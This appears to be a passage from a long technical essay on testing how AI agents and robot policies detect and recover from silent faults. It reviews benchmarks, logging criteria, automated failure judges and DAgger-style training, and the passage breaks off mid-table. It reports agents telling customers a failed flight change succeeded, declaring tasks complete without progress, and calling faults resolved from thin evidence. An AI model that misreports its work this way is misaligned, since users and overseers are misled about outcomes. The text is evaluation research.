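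In one of the data-quality scenarios, a user asks for India's current population and the tool returns the 2011 census figure instead of the 2024 figure. The tool's reply includes the year, but three of the five configurations presented the old figure as current. Automatic retries didn't help with such faults, because an outdated reply contains no error to trigger a retry. For the weakest agent, based on Llama 3.3 70B, retries raised the pass count on timeouts from 3 to 10 out of 10, but the count on stale data went from 4 to 3.

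These pass rates measure something narrower than recovery, because an agent generally passes if it acknowledges the problem instead of inventing an answer, whether or not it finishes the task. Mazumder and Lia also adapted 36 of the 40 tool-execution scenarios from an existing benchmark but wrote all the data-quality scenarios themselves, so some of the gap between the two groups may come from differences in difficulty. They advise treating the finding as a hypothesis.

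Most of the models in *AgentCheck* are now old, but newer ones also have trouble. *SWE-Shift* (2026) tested 17 coding systems in workspaces that changed while the systems worked. When a hidden fact or constraint became visible partway through, Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded in 16.2% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in 14.9%, while 13 systems scored zero. When the systems had to replace outdated evidence with current evidence, all 17 scored zero. That result can't be used to rank the systems, and it might come from a requirement that no agent would infer from the task. Showing that a scripted solution passes the same cases would help.

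### Dropped taps and moved buttons

Agents that operate a phone receive a new screenshot after each action, which makes them more like robots. In *AndroidReality*, Liu, Da and colleagues (2026) tested eight open models on 116 phone tasks, with one disturbance per task. Overall success fell by 13 to 36 percentage points.

In some tasks, the test software silently dropped a tap, so the agent may believe the screen has changed when it hasn't. The agent made the opposite error in the clinic task, where it believed a record was the same after it had changed. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) places both errors in one category, failure to detect a change in the environment.

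Liu and colleagues found that action faults, which include dropped and delayed taps, did the least damage to most of the models. One model with 8 billion parameters was an exception, losing 19.6 points to action faults and 13.6 to changes in display and layout. They attribute the smaller losses to agents repeating an action by default when the screen doesn't change as expected. A second tap repairs a dropped one whether or not the agent has worked out what happened. In other runs, the agent carried on as if the tap had worked, and sometimes declared the task complete on a screen that had never advanced.

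A test that only drops taps can therefore overstate how well agents detect failed actions. Mixing in delayed actions would help. If a switch responds late, a second tap turns it off again, so the agent has to check the switch before tapping again.

Changes to the layout caused a failure that looks more like a robot's. After the screen rotated or its display density changed, agents often tapped where a button used to be. The next screenshot showed the button somewhere else, but the agent kept tapping the same coordinates, in extreme cases dozens of times. A reminder to look again would probably not have been enough, because the agents already had screenshots showing where the button had moved.

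Liu and colleagues also added a step in which the model compares the screenshot with its recent actions and, if something seems wrong, tries a different action. For GUI-Owl-7B, this reduced failed tasks from 60 to 50 with disturbances and from 44 to 35 without them. Some of the improvement may come from the extra attempts rather than better detection.

### Is it fair to blame the agent?

Suppose a clerk looks up a clinic's address at 10:00, the session moves to a new address at 10:05, and the clerk books the old one at 10:10. Few managers would blame the clerk, who had no reason to doubt the address. By the same reasoning, a score of 0/16 in the clinic task reflects how well the evaluator hid the change. Kadu and colleagues accept part of this objection. They note that such a failure doesn't show that the agent ignored a known update, and they don't require the agent to check the page again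 to succeed.

One reason to count the failure is that the patient still goes to the wrong clinic, and a hospital considering the agent needs to know how often this will happen. Silent faults are also common in real software. *Experience Rot* (2026), which tests whether agents check a changed environment before they reuse past experience, cites a study of rules in production software interfaces. Of 61 rules that the documentation stated only in prose, 44 failed silently, compared with none of the 111 that a machine could check. An agent that recovers only after an error message would be poorly prepared for such systems.

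Both arguments can be right because they concern different things. If recovery means reaching a correct end after a disturbance, the agent didn't recover. Whether this reveals a weakness in the agent depends on whether a competent worker in its position would have looked again.

The model in *ERRAND* helps to make that standard precise. A recorded fact switches at random between true and false. Let q be the probability that it no longer holds. After a further time Δ without a check, this probability becomes:

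q(t + Δ) = q∞ + (q(t) − q∞)e^(−κΔ)

Here q∞ is the long-run probability that the record is wrong, and κ is the rate at which q approaches it. q is zero just after a check, then rises quickly for facts that change often and slowly for facts that rarely change. A simple rule is to check again when q times the loss from acting on a wrong value exceeds the loss from checking.

Suppose checking the address takes three actions, a wrong booking does as much harm as 200 wasted actions, and the agent read the address ten minutes ago. Checking again is worthwhile if q, the chance that the address is now out of date, is above 3/200, or 1.5%. If sessions never move back, q reaches 1.5% when a session moves at least once every 11 hours on average. An address that changes twice a year isn't worth checking again after ten minutes, but the number of seats left on a popular flight probably is.

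An agent in a test can't do this calculation unless it has some idea how often things change. The location changed in every main run of the clinic task, but the agent had no information that would lead it to expect that. An evaluator who wants to count a missing check as a mistake should give the agent a reason to check, such as a history of recent changes, a date on the record, or an instruction to use the value in force when it acts. The insurance instructions did this, so it is fairer to fault Sonnet 5 for its 1/10 than Opus 5 for its 0/16.

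The clinic runs with a reminder are harder to excuse. The agent had a prompt to verify the session and a link to the page, so checking took little effort. Although Kadu and colleagues don't treat an unused link as a broken instruction, a clerk who ignored such a reminder would deserve some criticism. The 2/16 result in that condition is therefore better evidence of a weakness than the 0/16 without the reminder.

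*LiveGeo* (2026) tested agents that made decisions about places in a simulated world that kept changing. The agents gathered most of their information at the start, and they observed every event that mattered in only 14.1% of runs in one setting and 11.8% in another. Agents that made more queries didn't reliably observe more of these events. In many runs, agents reported the relevant changes correctly but still made the wrong decision. An evaluator should therefore record whether the agent checked the right thing at a useful time, and score the decision separately.

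### How visible to make the change

A *visible* change appears in the agent's next observation without any extra action. A *discoverable* change appears only if the agent reopens the right record. An *announced* change comes with a message. Evaluators should choose the type of change based on the ability they want to measure.

A test of whether an agent can form a new plan should include a message that gives the new value or states plainly what has failed, and the alternatives should be easy to find. Otherwise the score will also depend on the agent's ability to detect the problem or search for a substitute.

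A test of whether an agent responds to evidence it did not ask for should make the change visible without a message about it. This is the closest match to moving a block in front of a robot's camera. The moved buttons in *AndroidReality* are an example.

A test of whether an agent looks again when it should needs a change that the agent can discover. The agent needs a reason to check, access to the current record and enough actions left to use it. The test should also include runs in which nothing changes, with a limit on actions, so that rechecking everything leaves fewer actions for the task.

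If an agent could discover a change but has no reason to check for it, the test measures how much harm silent changes would do in a deployment like the one simulated. The result is useful, but the evaluator should report it as a measure of reliability, not as evidence that the agent recovers badly.

When evaluators don't know the likely cause of failure, they can run the same cases with the same change at each level of visibility. If an agent fails when the change is discoverable but succeeds when it is visible, it probably isn't looking for changes. If it fails even when the change is visible, checking more often is unlikely to be enough. Opus 5's clinic results fit the first pattern, since it booked correctly in 15 of 16 cases once the new location was on the screen.

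## Checking whether the agent had the evidence in time

Running a case at several levels of visibility can show what usually goes wrong for an agent. A single failed run is harder to interpret, because the agent decides which records to open and when.

*SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a customer who asks an agent to change a flight. The evaluator blocks the update, but the tool still returns "status: success". In one run, the agent tells the customer that the flight has changed and only then opens the reservation. In another, the agent first opens the reservation, which still shows the old flight, and then tells the customer the same thing. A test that records only the false statement scores both runs the same, although only the second suggests that the agent ignored a contradiction.

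### Three moments to log

He and colleagues reconstruct three moments from the log of each run:

- *The false information arrives.* In the example, this is when the agent receives the false "success".
- *Sufficient counterevidence arrives.* Counterevidence is an observation that is enough to show the agent that the information is false. If it takes two records to reveal the contradiction, this moment is the arrival of the second.
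- *The agent first uses the affected fact.* It sends a message, calls a tool or hands over the task in a way that depends on whether the flight changed. Opening the reservation just to check it doesn't count.

Runs are sorted into three conditions: the counterevidence appears before the agent first uses the fact, after it, or not at all. Some runs fit none of these, because the agent never uses the fact or because the log doesn't show which came first.

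An agent that reads the reservation and correctly tells the customer that the change failed has also used the fact, so successful and failed runs have the same reference point. If evaluators timed the evidence against the first mistake instead, successful runs would have none, and nobody could work out how often agents with early evidence avoid the mistake.

Evaluators can use the same log for a silent change, such as the moved clinic session, where the agent's information was true when the agent received it. The first moment is then the time the record changed.

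### What counts as counterevidence

A record can be relevant to a false claim without contradicting it. He and colleagues therefore set five requirements:

- *Authority.* The source must be at least as authoritative on the point as the source of the false information. The stored reservation is; a customer's guess about it is not.
- *Entity.* The evidence must concern the same reservation, not another booking by the same customer.
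- *Scope.* It must concern the same request. A reservation page that the agent read before the update also shows the old flight, but it can't reveal whether the update worked.
- *Independence.* The evaluator's intervention must not have altered the source to agree with the false claim.
- *Sufficiency.* Together with what the agent already knows about the task and its tools, the evidence must be enough to contradict the claim. Knowledge that only the evaluator has doesn't count.

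Evaluators can easily misjudge whether an agent had enough evidence to detect a fault. In one of the study's retail faults, an order shows the wrong option for an item, such as the wrong colour. The product record lists every valid variant, but it contradicts the order only once the agent can tell which variant the item is. An evaluator who counts any look at the product record as counterevidence would wrongly conclude that some agents ignored evidence they didn't yet have.

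The scope of a check includes the period it covers. *Incident-Arena* (2026) describes a stress test in which an outside process reintroduced a database fault about once a second, so no repair could last. In 11 of 17 runs, the agent reported the fault resolved after a test write succeeded in the short interval before the fault returned. One successful write was too little evidence that the repair would last.

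The model's own knowledge doesn't count as counterevidence, because it never appears in the log as an observation. But models can fail to use it. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026), models adopted corrupted tool replies on 49.1% to 60.2% of the questions they answered correctly without the tool. To study this weakness, an evaluator needs a comparison run without the tool.

### Could the agent have found out in time?

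He and colleagues admit a case to the benchmark only if some legal course of action would reveal the fault before the agent first uses the affected fact. They must show this with a recorded example that starts from the agent's exact situation, with the fault in place, and uses only the agent's tools, permissions and information. For the flight change, it is enough to open the reservation after the update and before replying to the customer.

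The evaluators need a recording that includes the fault, because one without it can't show that the contradiction would appear. If they find no suitable course of action, they leave the case out, although one may still exist. They also reject contradictions that rest on coincidence. For example, a difference between an order price and the current catalogue price doesn't show that anything is wrong, because no rule requires the two to agree.

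The admission rule resembles the scripted solution in the clinic study, but the recorded example only has to expose the fault, not complete the task. The rule also doesn't establish whether the agent had a reason to check. *Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* (2026) reproduces a lesson that an agent stored in its memory after working with files, which was to trust explicit success messages and skip the extra check because "over-verification wastes steps". This is good advice when tools are reliable, but an agent that followed it would never discover a suppressed write.

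### When the booking never changed

The study uses the airline and retail environments of τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers. The evaluators suppressed a write, moved a return flight to an earlier date, changed a payment method's category, or changed an ordered item's option. They selected 30 cases for each of these four faults and ran five models, for 1,191 runs with a fault in total. Each model ran with a fault only on tasks it had first solved without one. Three of the models repeated their cases up to three times, but the main results use only the first repetition.

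The table shows when evidence arrived in the 141 suppressed-write runs. The counts for each model follow from the published percentages.

| Model | Before use | After use | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | 25 | 1 | 4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 29 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2 | 20 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1 | 6 | 20 |
| All runs | 57 | 27 | 57 |
| Runs that relied on the false success | 17 | 27 | 57 |

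Agents relied on the false success in 101 of the 141 runs, or 72%. In 84 of those runs, the agent had no evidence when it first used the fact, so the 72% doesn't measure how often agents ignored evidence. Every run without early evidence ended in reliance, which is unsurprising because an agent that hasn't reopened the reservation will normally repeat what the tool reported.

Of the 57 runs with early evidence, 17 (30%) still relied on the false success. The rate varied widely between models. The published counts imply that DeepSeek Flash relied on it in 13 or 14 of its 25 runs with early evidence, while GPT-5.6 Luna did so in one of 29. DeepSeek V4 Pro relied on the false success in all 30 of its runs, but it never had early evidence, so we can't tell from its results whether it would have used any.

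The interface strongly influenced whether agents looked. He and colleagues compared 115 matched pairs of runs from four of the models, with and without a cue to read the reservation again. Removing the cue reduced the number of runs in which the agent read it from 61 to 18, and the number with evidence before use from 54 to zero. Reliance rose from 76 runs to all 115. An evaluator who had tested only the version without the cue would have seen a 100% failure rate and learned nothing about how these models handle contradictory evidence.

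Another comparison suggests that the content of the evidence mattered, not just the act of looking. When the evaluators made the stored reservation match the false success, reliance rose from 47 of 56 pairs to all 56.

*Done Is Not Correct* (2026) tested agents that produce engineering drawings and models. Agents required to measure their work before declaring it finished produced 5 silent failures in 156 attempts, compared with 22 in 156 for agents that worked in a single step. Some of the improvement may come from the extra chances to fix mistakes in a multi-step process.

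The timing of evidence can also change between runs of the same model on the same case. It did so in 11 of the 89 combinations of model and case for which He and colleagues had usable repetitions. The recorded example used to admit a case therefore shows only that early evidence was possible, so an evaluator has to classify each run separately.

### Avoiding an error and correcting it later

In 14 of the 17 runs where the agent relied on the false success despite early evidence, it still endorsed that success in its last clear statement on the matter. In 26 of the 27 runs where the evidence came after the first use, the agent no longer endorsed it. Agents were much more likely to withdraw the mistake when they saw the reservation afterward than when they had made the mistake with the evidence in view.

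The higher correction rate in runs with late evidence may reflect the models more than the timing. Most of the runs with early evidence came from DeepSeek Flash, while 20 of the 27 with late evidence came from GPT-5.6 Terra and six from Claude Sonnet 5. The difference also didn't recur with the altered retail orders, where agents still endorsed the false option at the end of 20 of 32 runs with late evidence.

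An evaluator should therefore report separately whether the agent avoided the first error and whether it later changed its position. GPT-5.6 Terra would do well on these cases under a single recovery score based on the final message, although it told or acted on a falsehood in all 25 of its runs. The evaluator also needs to check the authoritative state, because a corrected message does not show that the agent has undone the effects of the error.

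### How well automated judges find the first error

Finding these moments by hand takes a lot of reading, so evaluators often give the log to another language model and ask where the run went wrong. To test this method, He and colleagues had three people label 120 runs independently, and a fourth settled any disagreements. In 88 of the runs, the reviewers could identify a step where the agent relied on the fault.

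A language-model judge that saw the log, the tool descriptions and the company's rules named the exact step in 34% of the 88 runs. Given a description of the fault and of what would contradict it, the judge named the exact step in 49%. The researchers also adapted a diagnostic system from *AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026). The system derives constraints for a run, checks each step against them and passes the violations to a language model. It found the exact step in 51% of runs.

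When the agent had relied on the fault, the adapted AgentRx recognised this in 93% of runs with early evidence and 90% with late evidence, but in only 9% with no evidence, because a log without a contradiction contains little for it to detect. If those rates held for the 101 suppressed-write failures, AgentRx would find about 16 of the 17 with early evidence, 24 of the 27 with late evidence and 5 of the 57 with none. Failures that occurred despite early evidence would then make up about 35% of those it found, compared with 17% of all 101.

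The judges also raised false alarms. The adapted AgentRx reported reliance in 16 of 30 faulted runs where the agent had not relied on the fault, compared with 8 of 39 runs without a fault. It seems to be partly detecting that something is wrong in the log, whether or not the agent relied on the fault.

The first error is not inherently hard to locate. When all three reviewers identified a step, they agreed on it in 84 of 86 cases. An automatic procedure built around the specific faults matched the final human label in 75 of the 79 cases where both found a step. Evaluators know what they changed and what would contradict it, so a program that searches for those events is likely to be more reliable than a general request to find the mistake.

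Higher scores in the literature may not hold for natural errors. Duan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RecordRoute*, trained a small model that found the faulty step in 90.86% of runs with injected errors but only 27.06% of runs with natural ones. Length may explain part of the gap, since the runs with injected errors average about 6 candidate steps and the natural ones about 27. Injected errors can also leave traces that give them away. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, examined one set of runs in which the agent's written reasoning almost always stopped at the injected error. Judges trained on that set scored at least 99.7%, then lost 31 to 99 points when the researchers added plausible reasoning after the error. Untrained judges, including Claude Sonnet 5, scored 56% to 59% and lost at most 9 points.

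The position of the labelled step can also inflate scores. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, found that always naming the last step was correct in 67% to 96% of the cases they studied. In their own set of 596 failed τ-bench runs, they used replay to confirm a step that put the goal out of reach in only 66. In most of the others, the agent had stopped too soon, and the label marked where it stopped.

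Language models struggle even to tell whether a run succeeded. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) tested whether five models could distinguish real successes from runs in which the agent wrongly claimed success. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, none scored above 0.65 with any prompt, even when given the full task specification. They tended to judge a run successful if its closing message was confident. All five models are now old, but a newer judge should pass the same kind of test before an evaluator relies on it.

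### What a robot's camera log leaves out

Robot tests usually need a simpler log than software agent tests do, because the first frame after a block moves normally shows its new position. If the policy received that frame before it reached for the old position, it had the evidence in time.

This shortcut fails when the camera can't see the change, such as when an object slips inside a closed gripper. It also fails while a policy is working through queued actions, since the camera may record the new scene well before the policy processes an image of it. The evaluator then has to log when the policy received a frame with enough information, which is much closer to the problem of evaluating software agents.

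*Recovering the View* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies robots that see only through a camera on a movable arm. During a simulated task, an obstacle appears between the camera and the object that matters, and the policy has to move the camera to see past it. The researchers measure how much of the object is visible, then subtract how much would have been visible if the camera had stayed still. The object's movement affects both figures equally, so the difference isolates the benefit of moving the camera.

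When obstacles appeared at unexpected times, π0.5 gained 34.4 percentage points of visibility and the team's own policy, A-FAR, gained 34.8. But π0.5 completed only 4.0% of the tasks, while A-FAR completed 20.3%. So on average, seeing less does not explain why π0.5 failed more often. The comparison is imperfect because the team trained π0.5 once on all five tasks but trained A-FAR separately on each. Average visibility also can't explain an individual failure. To do that, an evaluator would need the first frame that showed enough of the object.

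### Three claims and the log each one needs

An evaluator reporting a failed recovery test may claim that the fault spread, that the agent never looked, or that the agent looked and ignored what it saw. The table shows what each claim requires and how many of the suppressed-write runs support it.

| Claim | What the log must show | Supporting runs |
|---|---|---|
| The fault spread | The false information reached the agent, and a later message or action relied on it | 101 of 141 |
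| The agent never looked | Everything the agent received, with no sufficient counterevidence in it, and a demonstrated way to obtain some before use | 57 of 141 |
| The agent looked and ignored it | The exact counterevidence, its arrival before the first use, and reliance on the false information afterwards | 17 of the 57 with early evidence |

The remaining 27 runs support a different statement, that the agent acted first and looked later.

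Showing that the agent never looked at the evidence requires a complete log, because a missing tool reply could have contained it. Even if the agent never looked, looking might not have prevented the failure. Roh and Han (2026), in *Before Reasoning Can Fail*, tested this with agents that searched for documents and sometimes answered without opening any. When the software blocked answers until the agent had opened a document, accuracy on the affected questions rose by 14.9 to 19.9 points across three question sets. On the hardest set, it reached only about 37%, so most of those answers were still wrong after the agent had looked.

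Between 11% and 13% of the wrong answers in that study met the criteria for both inadequate reading and an error after reading a relevant passage. *ToolFailBench* (2026) gives each response only one label, such as skipping a tool or ignoring its result. For longer runs, it is safer to record the two problems separately, because one run can have both.

A claim that the agent looked and ignored the evidence needs even more care, because an agent can receive evidence without looking for it. When He and colleagues moved a return flight to an impossible date before the departure, the same reply also contained the outbound flight. Agents relied on the wrong date in all 149 runs. Tool descriptions can contain counterevidence too, so the log should include them. In *Experience Rot*, a calendar tool's field for participants is renamed from "attendees" to "guests", and the tool's current description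 lists the new name. Agents that had used the old version succeeded on only 49% of tasks where the description showed such a change, and they often failed because they repeated the old call. In both cases, the log can show that the agent received the evidence, but not that the agent noticed it.

Even an agent that notices a problem may not know that it can decline to answer. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) tested agents that had to report a count from a faulty data source. When a warning flagged the count as unreliable, they reported it anyway in 77.4% of runs. A short prompt that allowed the answer "cannot be determined" cut wrong answers after a warning from 70.1% to 18.2%. Without the warning, the prompt made almost no difference. Evaluators should therefore tell the agent that it may report a problem instead of completing the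 task. Otherwise, they may conclude that it ignored the evidence when it was following instructions.

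## Whether the agent has learned from recovery examples

An agent can detect a problem in time to fix it but not have learned how. Robot researchers usually blame the training data, because successful demonstrations contain few recoveries. If software agents' training data has the same gap, their recovery scores will depend heavily on which failures it included.

### How much one mistake can cost

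*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) gives the standard analysis, which compares two upper limits on the damage. Let e be the probability that the policy picks a wrong action at a given step, T the number of steps in the run, and 1 the most damage a single step can do.

For a policy that only imitates demonstrations, e describes the situations that the expert visited. As in the worst case described earlier, the policy may never recover from a slip. Charging a slip at any of the T steps with the full length of the run gives:

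extra cost ≤ T × e × T = eT²

With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the limit is 10 wrong steps in a run of 100. The earlier estimate of εT²/2 gives about 5, because it counts only the steps that remain after the slip.

The training method that Ross and colleagues propose, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), collects the missing examples:

1. Train a policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the policy act, at first sharing control with the expert, and record the situations it reaches.
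3. Ask the expert what to do in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to the training data, retrain the policy and repeat.

If the gripper closes beside the cup, the expert's choice of what to do next goes into the training data, even though no competent demonstrator would have missed the cup.

To see what this changes, imagine that the policy controls the first few steps of a run and the expert finishes it. Now give the policy one more step. The outcome changes only if the policy makes a mistake at that step, which happens with probability e, and the expert then repairs the damage at an extra cost of at most u. Moving from full expert control to full policy control takes T such changes, so:

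extra cost ≤ T × e × u = ueT

If an expert can repair any mistake in three steps, then u = 3 and the limit is 0.3 wrong steps instead of 10.

The comparison slightly overstates DAgger's advantage, because e now refers to the situations that the policy itself reaches, which are often harder. A policy that errs once in 1,000 steps in the expert's situations might err once in 100 in the situations it reaches itself, and the limit would then be 3. Ross and colleagues prove that, under some further assumptions, the repeated rounds find a policy that performs well in the situations it creates. In their experiments, the method beat earlier ones at steering a car in a racing game and at playing Super Mario Bros.

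### Mistakes that nobody can repair

The quantity u measures how much worse an expert does when it takes over after one mistake. It matters more for software than for most robot benchmarks because software mistakes range from trivial to permanent. The table uses invented but plausible values, again with e = 0.001 and T = 100.

| Mistake | Cost of repair, u | Limit on wrong steps, ueT |
|---|---|---|
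| Searching the wrong folder | 1 | 0.1 |
| Editing the wrong file under version control | 3 | 0.3 |
| Deleting the only copy of a file the task needs | up to 100 | up to 10 |

The limit in the last row is as high as for plain imitation, because labels on the situations the agent itself reaches don't help once no action can restore the file. The guarantee also uses the largest u the agent could encounter, so a single irreversible command among its tools can make the guarantee worthless.

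Splitting the mistakes by type is more informative. Suppose that nine in ten take three steps to repair and one in ten ruins the rest of the run, wasting up to 100 steps. The limit becomes 100 × (0.0009 × 3 + 0.0001 × 100), or about 1.3 wrong steps, of which the rare irreversible mistakes account for 1.0. Counting steps still understates the problem, since losing a customer database does far more harm than wasting 100 actions. An evaluator should therefore test separately whether the agent avoids irreversible actions while it is unsure, because skill at repair doesn't help after an irreversible mistake.

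### Disturbing the demonstrator

DAgger requires an unfinished policy to act, which can damage a real robot, and people have to name the right action without being in control. *DART* (Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017) instead adds random noise to the actions of a person or program demonstrating the task. The noise pushes the demonstrator slightly off course, and the recording includes the corrections that follow. The method estimates how large the trained policy's errors are likely to be and sets the noise to match.

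Someone training a software agent could imitate this by occasionally replacing a strong agent's command with a faulty one and recording the repair. Making the noise realistic is difficult. A robot's errors are often small deviations in movement, which random noise resembles fairly well. A coding agent's typical error is to edit the wrong file for a plausible reason, but random changes to its commands would mostly produce typos.

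### Failures that happened and failures that researchers made

Recent robot benchmarks start policies from the middle of runs that went wrong. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *RoboRecover*, built 2,000 such starting points in two simulators, LIBERO and RoboTwin, and set aside 200 in each for testing. They obtained them in three ways:

- *Natural* failures come from policies that went wrong on their own.
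- *Action-perturbed* failures come from policies whose movements the researchers disturbed with random noise during the first 150 steps.
- *Human-built* failures come from an operator who spoiled the scene with a hand controller and then completed the task, to show that it was still possible.

The RoboTwin cases are all natural. The simulator recreates a failure by replaying the recorded actions, and the policy under test then takes over with a full allowance of new steps. The table shows the percentage of successful trials for the six policies tested in LIBERO. The LIBERO test set contains 42 natural, 127 action-perturbed and 31 human-built cases.

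| Policy | Normal start | All failures | Natural | Action-perturbed | Human-built |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnifoLM | 98.8 | 48.0 | 59.5 | 43.6 | 50.3 |
| Cosmos Policy | 97.8 | 52.1 | 70.5 | 48.0 | 43.9 |
| Fast-WAM | 96.8 | 54.0 | 67.1 | 52.8 | 41.3 |
| π0.5 | 94.2 | 64.4 | 58.1 | 65.0 | 70.3 |
| Being-H0.5 | 91.7 | 46.8 | 55.7 | 45.8 | 38.7 |
| π0 | 85.2 | 37.8 | 48.6 | 32.6 | 44.5 |

UnifoLM has the best score from a normal start but only the fourth-best recovery score. Li and colleagues correctly conclude that normal success does not determine recovery, but this leaves open how well normal success predicts recovery. The rank correlation between the published scores on the two tests is 0.43 in LIBERO and 0.83 in RoboTwin, where 1 means the tests rank the policies identically and 0 means the rankings are unrelated. Both figures are rough because each simulator has only six policies.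 One likely reason for the difference is that five of the six LIBERO policies score close together, above 91%, from a normal start, while the RoboTwin scores range from 34.5% to 83.8%. Normal success may be a fair guide to recovery unless the normal test is too easy to separate the policies.

The size of the drop is harder to interpret. Li and colleagues kept a failure only if four reference policies together recovered from it in 2 to 18 of 20 attempts. This removes trivial and hopeless cases, but it also means that 48% doesn't estimate how often UnifoLM would recover in use. In RoboTwin, π0.5 fell only from 34.5% to 32.6%. A human operator who took over in 50 of the LIBERO cases completed 82% of them, so some are hard for people too.

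The source of the failures also changes the ranking. π0.5 leads overall but comes fourth on natural failures, apparently because 12 of the 42 natural cases were its own failures, and it recovered from those only 30% of the time. On the other 30 cases, the recovery rates work out to 69% for π0.5 and 62% for Cosmos Policy, based on the published figures. Cosmos Policy had supplied none of the 42 cases. A shared pool of failures puts the policies that contributed to it at a disadvantage.

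RoboTwin shows the same pattern more strongly. The four policies that supplied the cases recovered from their own failures in 15% to 20% of trials, while the best other policy for each group recovered in 58% to 70%, so the situations were often recoverable. Part of this gap comes from how the cases were selected, though. The annotators discarded a natural case if the original policy later got back on course, so in every remaining case that policy had already failed to recover at least once.

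Policies rank differently again when changes are made before a run starts. Li and colleagues compared their results with published scores from LIBERO-Plus, which alters the camera, lighting or layout in advance. Of the four policies that another team evaluated together on LIBERO-Plus, Fast-WAM scored lowest, with 51.5%, but it came second on recovery. Cosmos Policy scored 82.2% on LIBERO-Plus and 52.1% on recovery. The trained versions of the policies may differ between the two sets of results, so the reversal is suggestive at best.

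A single recovery score also hides which errors a policy can recover from. In RoboTwin, the policy LingBot-VA recovered in 86% of trials when the arm was badly placed while approaching an object, but in only 22% when the problem arose while it was putting the object down.

### What recovery demonstrations added

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-Recover*, test the explanation from training data more directly. They trained six models on ordinary LIBERO demonstrations and collected 2,178 states from failures that such models had run into without any deliberate disturbance. One of the six, OpenVLA-OFT, completed 97.1% of ordinary tasks from a normal start. From the failure states it averaged 23.0% across the four groups of tasks. (The paper's text gives 20.8%, which doesn't match its own table.)

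These states arose naturally, but before each trial the evaluators shifted objects by up to 2 cm, and they started half the trials with the gripper fully closed. These changes may account for some of the drop.

The results depend on how much the robot has to correct. On one group of tasks, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 56.9% of trials when it only had to repeat an action and 30.8% when it had to adapt the action to a moved object. The rate fell to 8.9% when it first had to restore an object's position, and to 3.9% when it had to clear another object out of the way. In one example, even after training on recovery examples, the robot reaches for a wine bottle when a bowl is blocking the path, and pushes the bowl around.

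Adding recovery examples to the training data helped only a little, which suggests that missing examples were not the whole problem. Four people recorded 3,184 recoveries from 413 of the failures. Liu and colleagues trained models on a mixture of these recoveries and the original demonstrations, and left those 413 failures out of the test. The recovery rate rose from 17.8% to 21.2% for GR00T N1.5 and from 23.0% to 25.4% for OpenVLA-OFT, even though recoveries made up 40% of the video frames in the mixture.

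Success from a normal start hardly changed, going from 86.5% to 87.2% for GR00T and from 97.1% to 96.6% for OpenVLA-OFT. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that the learned skill doesn't transfer to mistakes that arise during ordinary runs, but a rough calculation suggests otherwise. If GR00T recovers from 17.8% of its mistakes and still fails 13.5% of ordinary runs, about 16% of its runs must go wrong at some point. Rescuing another 3.4 in every 100 of those runs would raise ordinary success by about 0.6 points, close to the 0.7 observed. For OpenVLA-OFT, the expected gain is less than a tenth of a point, too small to detect. The calculation assumes that ordinary runs go wrong in the same ways as the test cases, but it shows that the ordinary success rate is a poor measure of better recovery.

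The comparison is also weak because the extra training used different settings from the original training and froze the part of the model that processes images. A fair control would have continued training on ordinary demonstrations alone, with the same settings as the extra training.

The training cases in *RoboRecover* produced a larger gain. Li and colleagues looked for cases where π0.5 usually failed and another policy usually succeeded, and trained a separate controller on the successful recoveries. When that controller took over for 30 steps and then returned control to π0.5, the recovery rate rose from 64.4% to 71.2%. Rewinding the robot by 30 steps, with no new training, gave a rate of 74.0%. Recovery examples help robots, but these experiments don't support the idea that a few thousand of them solve the problem.

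### Corrections for coding agents

DAgger is easier to use in software because a stronger language model can serve as the expert and answer thousands of queries, which would tire a person. Two groups have tried this with coding agents, and both measured the result on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs from open-source projects where a fix counts if it passes the project's tests.

In *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) have the weaker student model begin each run. At a random turn among roughly the first 30, the expert takes over, with access to the student's history, and finishes the task. In their published example, the student fails to find the bug in 29 turns, then the expert finds it and submits a fix. The researchers discard runs that fail the tests or contain long repetitive stretches, and train the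 student to imitate only the expert's steps, with its own earlier steps kept as context.

The larger student model had 32 billion parameters and had already trained on 2,000 runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which also served as the expert. The table shows the results of further training.

| Further training | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|
| None | 31.2% |
| 3,000 complete expert runs | 36.0% |
| 961 corrected runs and 961 complete expert runs | 39.0% |
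| 961 corrected runs and 2,000 complete expert runs | 40.0% |
| The 40.0% recipe, but also imitating the student's own steps | 31.8% |
| The 40.0% recipe, but keeping repetitive runs | 36.4% |

Training on fewer than 2,000 runs, half of them corrected, worked better than training on 3,000 complete expert runs. The row at 31.8% is more surprising because all of those runs ended in a correct fix, yet imitating the student's part of them removed almost all of the gain. When Lauffer and colleagues trained the student only on its own successful runs, its performance fell severely. Such training neither helped a 7-billion-parameter student much nor harmed it.

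A run can pass the tests despite containing much poor work. If an agent reads the same file 20 times and then fixes an easy bug, training it to imitate that run reinforces the 20 readings as well as the fix. The result is therefore a reason not to treat success as proof that every step was worth copying. It doesn't show that all learning from an agent's own runs is harmful, since reinforcement learning can also lower the probability of actions that led to failure.

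*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) stays closer to the original method. At each turn, either the student or the teacher is picked at random to act, and the teacher acts less often as training goes on. The teacher records what it would have done at every turn, and the student learns from that. The students were two Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, the teacher was a 30-billion-parameter coding model, and the training tasks were 2,338 other bugs.

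| Training method | 4B student | 8B student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
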